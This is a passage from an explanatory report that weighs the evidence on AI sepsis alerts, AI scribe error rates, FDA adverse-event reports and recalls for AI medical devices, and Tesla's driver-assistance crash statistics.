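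The two results differ because the usual per-patient method relies on hindsight. For a patient who developed sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alert. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they had less time to trigger a false alert. Nurses see alerts as they arrive and do not know who will become ill, so the second result is closer to their experience.

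Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been useful. Wong and colleagues judged individual predictions in four health systems and found higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.85, for sepsis in the next 12 hours. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Even so, staff in those health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

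These figures don't measure whether patients are better off. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research that does. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, which covers the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, there was still no reliable evidence that sepsis warning systems improve patients' outcomes. The alerts may not help if doctors ignore them or would have acted just as quickly without them.

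### Can a sepsis model travel?

Duke University's Sepsis Watch has worked well far from where it was built, so the Epic results don't hold for every sepsis model. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on about 205,000 patients at four sites in a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, a narrower spread than the new Epic model's across its four health systems.

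The study also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.18 to 0.25. This measure is roughly the average share of alerts that are correct across all levels of sensitivity, so most alerts would be false at most useful thresholds. The results are good evidence that a sepsis model can work at other hospitals, but they are not independent, because Duke's own team ran the test. They also cannot show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model, because the two studies included different patients.

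### How often do AI scribes make mistakes?

Clinicians are supposed to check and sign every note that an AI scribe drafts. Vendors publish accuracy figures, but these often depend on an unstated rule about what counts as an error. One vendor reported that its notes captured 90.2 percent of the relevant information, but it counted only major or critical gaps as defects. Pieces Technologies' hallucination figure, which led to a settlement with Texas, similarly depends on what counts as "severe".

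The most detailed outside count comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three unnamed commercial scribes. In 57 of the consultations, British doctors saw actors who played patients. Another 45 were simulated American appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with details that scribes tend to get wrong. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565.

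The AI model Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these by comparing the note with the transcript, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed findings in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of all the notes. Because several searches often found the same mistake, Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

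Some of the errors were dangerous. One note halved a patient's maximum dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one consultation, the doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed his mind, but two products recorded the splint as fitted. A patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

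The test conditions account for some of this. The scribes had no patient record to consult, whereas a scribe in a real clinic can often take the patient's name and sex from one. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8 percent of the notes had an error. Notes from the researchers' own scripts had fewer errors than the others, so the scripts did not inflate the result. The rate was highest, at 43.4 percent, in the consultations between real doctors and actors.

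The rule for confirming an error made a much larger difference. Fox and colleagues reviewed the possible errors in a fifth of the notes again under different standards. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
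|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The measured error rate for the same notes therefore ranged from 28 to 97 percent. Clinicians' judgements did not settle which figure is closer to the truth. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the models had confirmed, and an independent doctor upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers also mixed in 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the two doctors judged all of those genuine as well. Either the strict standard excludes many real errors, or doctors tend to accept any error flagged to them.

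Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so their advice that buyers should demand better evaluation suits its business. They used none of Composo's commercial products in the study, and they published their prompts, findings and software so that others can repeat the method. But they withhold the tested products' names and notes, so nobody else can check the results for each product.

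Differences in method also make earlier audits hard to compare. Omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in the published audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but only 23 percent in their own count. Their review models often rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The results are much closer in the one comparison that uses the same unit. Doctors in a pilot study found accidental omissions in 18 percent of 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinics, and Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4 percent of notes.

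### What auditors, doctors and patients have found

Supply Ontario, which buys for the province's public sector, tested AI scribes before approving them. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the medical professionals' comments on the 20 approved products. Notes from nine products contained made-up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Notes from twelve listed a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Notes from seventeen left out important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests.

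These products won approval because accuracy made up only 4 percent of the total score, compared with 30 percent for having a presence in Ontario, and had no minimum mark. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum marks for future AI purchases, but it disagrees that accuracy should carry more weight.

The audit reports how many products made each type of error in two short tests, so it cannot show how often these errors occur in real consultations. The true results may have been worse, because vendors produced the notes unobserved and could have run a recording several times and submitted the best version. Will Falk, a health care consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. The purchasing arrangement began only in April 2025, so "several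 years" may be an exaggeration, but current products could well do better.

Doctors who use AI scribes report both frequent errors and good notes. In August 2025, the survey *Ambient AI in Primary Care* asked 1,003 British general practitioners about the tools, and 141 were using one. Of these users, 32 percent saw errors often or always, and 14 percent reported errors with significant or critical implications. Yet 55 percent rated the scribe's notes better than standard notes, and 80 percent said they spent less time on documentation. These are impressions from doctors who chose to use a scribe, and few are likely to have checked their notes against a recording.

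Patients have also found mistakes that clinicians missed. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in health service records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a test result of "null demyelination", meaning no loss of the protective coating around nerve fibres. The scribe left out "null", which reversed the meaning. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. At least 27 scribes are in use across the health service in England.

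*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from the watchdog Healthwatch England, reports a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts from people who volunteered their experiences. One account came from a health professional who found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary, which staff said was a typo. Accounts like these show that serious errors get past the clinician's check, but not how often.

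### Are human notes any better?

An error rate for AI scribes means little without an error rate for the human-written notes they replace. One in four adults surveyed for Healthwatch England had noticed a mistake in their medical records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. But that figure covers a person's whole record and only the mistakes the person noticed, so it cannot be compared with an error rate per note.

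Fox and colleagues did not include human notes in their count, but they describe two studies that compared AI and human notes directly. In one, reviewers found hallucinations in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of doctors' notes on the same consultations. A scribe vendor wrote that study, and it relied on a single yes-or-no question. Its standard for hallucination may also be very broad, since a fifth of doctors' own notes met it. In the other study, 30 raters scored notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality.

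Both results favour human notes, which seems to conflict with the British doctors' preference for their scribe's work. One possible reason is that people writing a note for a study take more care than a doctor at the end of a busy clinic. Healthwatch England concludes that it is still unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians. To settle the question, researchers would need to record ordinary consultations and count the errors in both kinds of note by the same method.

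### Why few of these failures become incident reports

Most of the failures in this evidence were found because someone looked for them. When a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, staff see nothing to report, and the patient gets the same care as without the software. Staff do see false alerts, but these usually take up time without causing obvious injury. At Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020. That was an important finding about the product, but it did not involve an incident that harmed anyone.

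An AI scribe's error tends to be hard to trace afterward. If the clinician notices it and corrects the draft, the final note shows no sign of the near miss. If the clinician misses it, the error enters the record over a doctor's signature and looks like the doctor's own mistake. Ontario's approved scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had read the note. Patients could catch some of the remaining errors, but many do not know to look for them. In Healthwatch England's poll, nearly 90 percent of people with a recent appointment were not aware of a scribe being used, either because there was none or because nobody had told them.

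The law often does not require a report when an AI scribe makes an error. Guidance from July 2026 by Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, says that a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Australia also excludes scribes that only transcribe from its medical device rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration was still consulting in August 2026 on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, and its public database, MAUDE, covers only devices. The MHRA's position relies on the clinician's review, but errors also go unrecorded at that stage.

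The public incident databases contain some of these cases, but their information is second-hand. The AI Incident Database's entry on the sepsis model's failures came from a press article about the Michigan study. The OECD monitor's entry, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), is based on the auditor's report, not a report from a clinic. NHS England takes a more direct approach, telling organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and keep auditing their own notes. But it has not set a standard for counting errors, so two suppliers with equally good products could report very different rates.

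## What do reports to the US regulator show about AI medical devices?

Companies that make medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA publishes these reports in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The reports have drawn attention to possible faults in particular AI products, but without figures on how often a product is used, researchers can rarely use them to confirm or refute a claim about its accuracy.

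### How an AI device reaches the market

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, but it usually doesn't have to run a new trial on patients. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product that nobody tested rigorously.

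Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that 668 of 691 AI devices had gone through 510(k) clearance by July 2023. Another 20 went through De Novo review, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk, and three through premarket approval, the most demanding route. About a third of the AI devices with 510(k) clearance descend from products without AI. A company can therefore add AI to an existing product and use the older version as the comparison.

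Few companies have tested whether patients do better when doctors use these devices. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list in December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to trials that the company had publicly registered in advance. Results had been posted for twelve devices. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital. Twenty-eight of the 34 trials mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome.

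The count of 34 is a minimum, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries and did not look systematically for unregistered studies. The other 1,323 devices may still have been tested. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, or 56 percent. Such a study can use stored scans, and it may show that the software finds tumours without showing that anyone lives longer as a result. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI devices with other devices, so these figures don't show that AI devices have weaker evidence.

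The FDA's public summaries also often omit accuracy results. Lin, Jain and colleagues found sensitivity figures for 24 percent of devices, specificity figures for 22 percent and positive predictive values for 6 percent. For most devices, outsiders therefore have no official figure from the clearance evidence to compare with field performance.

### Who has to report, and how fast

After a device goes on sale, the reporting duties depend on who learns of the problem. The manufacturer deadlines below come from FDA's *Attachment C*, the hospital deadlines from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and the importer deadlines from *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from the professional society RAPS. Each deadline is counted from when the company or hospital becomes aware of the event.

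| Who reports | Event | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Hospital or other user facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
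| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |

The reporting threshold for deaths and injuries is low. The manufacturer must report if its device "may have caused or contributed" to the harm, and the information can come from any source. It must also report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to play a part in such harm. But hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and individual doctors and patients don't have to report anything, so the manufacturer may never learn of an event it would have had to report.

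A MAUDE entry gives the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), codes for the problem and a written description. It is an allegation or a notification, not the result of an FDA investigation. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. It also allows some companies to group certain malfunctions into a summary report, and 552 of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study were eligible for summary reporting. The number of reports can therefore be higher or lower than the number of incidents.

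In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a combined database for drugs, devices and other products that was due to replace MAUDE in May. The new system does not change what companies have to report, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The studies described here all used MAUDE.

### TruDi: eight reports before AI, at least 100 after

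The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system and called this "a leap forward". *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, compares the FDA reports from before and after the change.

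In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, without AI, there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since AI was added, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and another patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose.

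Two patients had strokes after sinus operations in Texas in 2022 and 2023, and both are suing. They allege that damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to the strokes and that TruDi's AI contributed. One patient alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to rush the technology to market and set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of it. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

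Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the AI and any injury. In its view, the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, partly because a court order keeps key records confidential.

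The increase in reports is unlikely to be due to chance. Reports rose from 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), a more than ninefold increase. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for a count of eight is 3.5 to 15.8. Even at the upper limit, the earlier rate would have produced only about 21 reports in four years.

The counts can't show the risk per operation, because there are no public figures for how often surgeons used TruDi. The risk of a reported problem in each operation hardly changed if surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, but rose more than fourfold if use only doubled. Even if the risk of a reported problem rose, the AI might not be responsible, because the lawsuits may have prompted more reports and Acclarent may have changed other parts of the system when it added the AI.

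Acclarent said that the AI software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported injuries, however, involve the position of the instruments. Someone with access to the software and the operating records would have to check whether the machine learning affects the displayed position, and whether the surgeons were using it at the time.

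"A leap forward" contains no number, so no one can use the reports to refute it. If Acclarent's owner published the number of operations done with each version of the software, outsiders could at least compare injuries per operation before and after the change.

### Medtronic's heart monitors: sixteen reports or one error?

Medtronic uses AI to filter alerts from its small heart monitors, which doctors implant under the skin. The company advertises that the AI greatly reduces false alerts and keeps the true ones, but also warns that it can misclassify real abnormal rhythms or pauses. Reuters found at least 16 reports to the FDA of monitors allegedly failing to recognise such events. None of the reports mentioned an injury.

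Medtronic reviewed all 16 reports and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to data display problems and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some. It declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. Knowing whether the AI or the display failed is useful to an engineer, but either failure leaves the patient in the same position if the doctor never sees the abnormal rhythm.

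Neither count proves or disproves the advertised claim. To test it, heart specialists would have to review a sample of all the recordings, including those the AI dismissed as false alarms.

### What the reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of how well the FDA's reporting system works for AI. It uses 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 devices. Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent: a laboratory system from bioMérieux that identifies microbes, and a blood glucose meter that DarioHealth sells directly to consumers.

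Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports. Their breakdown doesn't support a figure that high, because the four largest product categories contain 776 reports, or 82 percent. Either way, a total for "AI devices" mostly reflects a few products.

These counts are a poor guide to which products are worse. Some of the glucose meter's problems came from its users, including a man who had used expired test strips. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that had failed to reach the right people.

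All 943 reports omit the location of the event. Without it, analysts cannot tell when several errors came from the same hospital. Location is also missing from about 90 percent of reports on medical devices in general, so this gap is mostly a weakness of MAUDE itself. The date is missing from 32 percent of the AI device reports and the reporter's occupation from 30 percent, compared with 22 and 13 percent for devices overall.

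The event categories are unreliable too. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' sample involved users of the glucose meter, but the descriptions don't indicate that the meter was to blame. In another case, a heart analysis service gave a patient a false negative result. The company recorded an injury and later traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software.

In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) extended the collection to 1,852 reports by mid-2025 and used the AI model GPT-4.1 to classify the type of event in those with a usable description. The model's classification differed from the manufacturer's in 119 of 1,841 reports. Human reviewers compared the two classifications in a sample of these 119 without knowing which was which. When they preferred one, they chose the model's 88 percent of the time.

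In one of these reports, the manufacturer recorded an injury although the patient had died. She was 78 and unable to speak or understand what staff said to her. During an MRI scan she vomited and stopped breathing, and staff could not see her distress because of the camera's position. The device is on the FDA's AI list, but nothing in the description suggests that AI played a part.

The same problem affects the overall counts. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the list, of which at least 115, or 8 percent, mention software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest probably concern ordinary hardware. Li and colleagues found, for example, that many reports of poor image quality came from one ultrasound system with faulty probes. Searching for software-related words will miss AI errors if the person who wrote the report did not know the cause.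 Regulators' naming systems have no codes for AI devices, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out, so researchers have to find these devices largely by hand.

*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16 percent described actual harm and 4 percent near misses. These percentages are shares of reports, not of uses or even of errors, but people also commonly mistake such shares for the risk to patients. The review found no estimate of harm from medical AI that accounts for the amount of use.

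### Why a gradual loss of accuracy is not a malfunction

Suppose an AI tool reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 50 show cancer. Its sensitivity is 90 percent, so it misses five cancers. The hospital then buys new scanners, and the tool's sensitivity falls to 80 percent, so it misses ten. The decline could lead to deaths, but nobody can tell from a single scan whether the miss is one of the five extra ones or one of the five the hospital expected when it bought the tool. Doctors also may not discover a missed cancer until much later.

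Babic and colleagues make the same point about tools that give probabilities. If a tool gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the tool has not necessarily failed, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80 percent chance each and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are clearly wrong. That failure can be seen only across the whole group, but the FDA's reporting rules deal with individual events.

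A device may perform worse because its patients have changed, which is called covariate shift, or because the relationship between their characteristics and the disease has changed, which is called concept drift. Neither is an adverse event under the rules, and nor is a tool being so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should report every three months on significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use the device.

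To detect a loss of accuracy, someone has to compare the tool's results with what happened to all the patients, as researchers did with the sepsis models. The FDA has some capacity to look for such problems itself. Scientists in one specialist unit tested devices' algorithms in various clinical situations and checked whether performance declined over time. The unit lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025, according to current and former employees who spoke to Reuters. The US health department says the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products.

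### How often do companies recall AI devices?

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that the FDA considers to violate the law. The product may stay in use while the company fixes it. Companies usually act voluntarily, but the FDA can order a recall if they fail to deal with a dangerous defect. A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a MAUDE report, because the company has normally accepted that something needs fixing.

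Four studies counted recalls of AI devices in overlapping periods: Ren's, Lin and Jain's, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), and *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | AI devices examined | Devices with a recall | Recalls |
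|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Jain and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 |

The share of devices with a recall is similar in the three studies that give it. There are many more recalls than recalled devices because some devices had many recalls, including one with 27. Lee and colleagues also counted each recall once for every device it covered, so a recall of three devices counts as three. The remaining differences probably come from different cut-off dates and ways of matching recalls to devices.

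These studies have left conflicting impressions of whether AI devices are worse than others. Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls, or 43 percent, came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Reuters described this as about twice the recall rate of all devices authorised under similar rules, but the result measures how early recalls came. Lin, Jain and colleagues write that AI devices have lower recall rates than other devices. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, because a group of products can have few recalls but have them early.

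The evidence that AI devices have a lower recall rate is weak. Lin, Jain and colleagues compared their figure with those in earlier papers, some of which covered surgical devices and implants. Chen and colleagues also found a lower rate, with about 18 recalls per 100 AI devices and 26 per 100 other 510(k) devices. But many of the other devices have been on the market for much longer, which gave their makers more time to recall them. A fair comparison would use recalls per year on the market for AI software and for similar software without AI.

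The recalls also look earlier than they otherwise would because many of the devices were new. If the FDA cleared a device in 2024, any recall by November of that year came within the device's first year. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by estimating the share of devices that remained free of recalls over time. By that estimate, 3.4 percent had a recall in the first year, another 3.1 percent in the next two years and 1.7 percent in the two after that. The risk does seem highest in the first year, but without the same calculation for devices without AI, it isn't clear that AI devices are unusual.

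### Do clinical studies before clearance prevent recalls?

Ren and colleagues found that 13 of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study had been recalled (2.6 percent), compared with 17 of the 218 devices without one (7.8 percent). Of another 180 devices with no information about studies, 13 had been recalled (7.2 percent). The approximate 95 percent intervals are 1.5 to 4.4 percent for devices with a study and 4.9 to 12.1 percent for those without, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the threefold gap.

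The difference in recall risk between devices with and without a clinical study is smaller and less certain after accounting for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimated the chance of a recall within a year as 3.7 percent with a clinical study (interval 1.2 to 12.7 percent) and 4.9 percent without one (1.6 to 16.8 percent). The intervals overlap almost completely. The estimates are imprecise because only 43 devices were recalled and there were more than 30 characteristics to consider.

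Hardware was a much clearer predictor of recalls. Companies had recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only devices. If devices with hardware were also less likely to have a clinical study, that could explain part of the raw gap in recall rates between devices with and without a study.

Two other studies found a stronger link between testing and later problems. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. Li and colleagues found that devices with clinical testing had less than half the rate of first reports to MAUDE. The rate was more than six times as high for devices whose predicate had a history of recalls as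 for those whose predicate had none.

All three studies found an association in the same direction, which is a reason to take it seriously. This doesn't establish that testing prevents faults, because careful companies may both test more and build better products. The link to predicates with recalls is also hard to interpret, since a new model may share hardware with the old one, and its manufacturer may be unusually thorough about reporting.

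### What the recalls were for

Software causes a larger share of recalls for AI devices than for other devices. Chen and colleagues attribute 46 percent of AI device recalls to software, compared with 9 percent for other 510(k) devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues put the share for AI devices at 75 percent. But a software fault is not necessarily a fault in the AI. Their examples include images flipped left to right, wrong radiation doses, and a viewer that could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans. Other recalls involved a weak battery and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

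Lin, Jain and colleagues give one example for each of the 40 devices. Only one, "low sensitivity" that delayed diagnosis and treatment, clearly describes software that missed too many cases, which is the failure most relevant to an accuracy claim.

Researchers found no public incident reports for many recalled devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues found no adverse events in MAUDE for 26 of their 40. Ren and colleagues could match no MAUDE report to 29 of their 43, and for 22 of those they found no safety notice from European regulators either. Some reports may exist under a slightly different product name. Where none exist, the companies must have learned of the faults in some other way, such as through their own tests or complaints that fell below the reporting threshold.

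## Are driver-assistance systems as safe as their makers say?

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises at all times. Tesla's best-known systems are Autopilot, which drivers have used mostly on highways, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles junctions and city streets. Tesla claims its cars crash far less often with Full Self-Driving on. Its data show fewer serious crashes per mile on every type of road, but the advantage is much smaller than the headline figure, and the published data aren't enough to determine how much of it comes from the software.

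### What companies have to report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021 to learn quickly of crashes that might reveal a defect. The order applies to the carmakers, equipment makers and operators it names, but not to drivers or independent dealers. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a driver-assistance crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious. A crash counts as serious if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car, or an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles. The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it has not checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

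The 2025 amendment, which took effect on June 16 of that year, relaxed several deadlines and thresholds:

| Most serious result of the crash | Deadline before | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, driver assistance | 5 days | No report |
| Vehicle towed away, automated driving | 5 days | 5 days |
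| Other property damage, automated driving | Monthly, for all crashes | Monthly, but not for some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less |

According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, even though NHTSA's own follow-up often began days later. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. The change makes trends harder to follow, because dropping the tow-away rule would have reduced driver-assistance reports even if the cars crashed just as often.

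Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Without the version, an outsider may not be able to tell Autopilot from Full Self-Driving. NHTSA probably left mileage out of its crash-reporting order because it designed the order to find defects rather than to calculate crash rates.

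Even with mileage data, crash counts would be hard to compare between carmakers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Tesla's cars transmit such data, so its count may be higher partly for this reason.

Tesla's reports have also arrived late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of reports that the company had filed months after the crashes. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In October NHTSA asked Tesla to list past system failures, confirm that it had finished searching its older data, and explain why it had not reported a crash that killed four people (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

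### How Tesla gets its headline figure

Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have, according to the Motorhead newsletter's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). Slightly older figures show how much such a claim depends on the comparison group. In late 2025 Tesla reported about 5.1 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving, according to *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the company's comparison figures from early 2026 as 660,000 miles for the average US driver and 2.2 million for people driving Teslas manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

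On these figures, cars using Full Self-Driving went 7.7 times as far between major collisions as the average US car. But manually driven Teslas went 3.3 times as far as the average, so Full Self-Driving accounts for at most a factor of 2.3. The rest comes from comparing Teslas and their owners with all other cars and drivers. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, so many lack the safety features of a recent Tesla.

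The US average is also a rough estimate. For its own cars, Tesla counts a major collision when the airbags or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, deploys. For the US average, it divides all miles driven in the United States by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. A car with a dented bumper can therefore count as a major collision in the US average because the other car needed towing, while a Tesla with the same damage would count only if its own restraints had deployed.

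Tesla calculated its separate US averages for highways and other roads by splitting the national figure in the proportions it had found in its own manually driven fleet, so they aren't independent measurements. The company acknowledges that its assumptions may raise or lower the US average, and notes that many crashes are never reported to the police. It considers the comparison between Teslas the most direct one, and says this comparison shows a "clear and undeniable" improvement.

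An older study suggests that Tesla's estimate makes human drivers look too dangerous. Researchers recorded about 3,500 US drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. According to the data in Goodall (2023), *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, airbags deployed once every 3.7 million miles after weighting by driver age. That rate rests on only about nine crashes, so the true figure could plausibly be from one per 2 million miles to one per 8 million. Even 2 million miles is three times Tesla's estimate of 660,000. Tesla's wider definition of a crash, which includes seat-belt tensioner activations, may explain some of the gap.

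Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, also considers the comparison figure overstated. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, however, he approves of Tesla's choice to count crashes regardless of who was to blame.

### What changed when Tesla revised its method

From 2018, Tesla's quarterly reports gave the average distance between crashes but not the number of crashes or the total miles. In the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Autopilot therefore appeared to make a Tesla 6.4 times safer.

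In November 2025 Tesla published a more detailed report on Full Self-Driving. The report separated highways from other roads and, as *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* notes, defined major and minor collisions for the first time. Figures from early 2026 put the advantage over manually driven Teslas at a factor of 2.3 instead of 6.4. The new method can't explain the whole change, because the two ratios involve different systems and roads, but 2.3 is a far more cautious claim.

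Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has studied Tesla's figures for years, said Full Self-Driving seemed to perform fairly well on the surface, but added, "I put very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions."

### Highways and city streets

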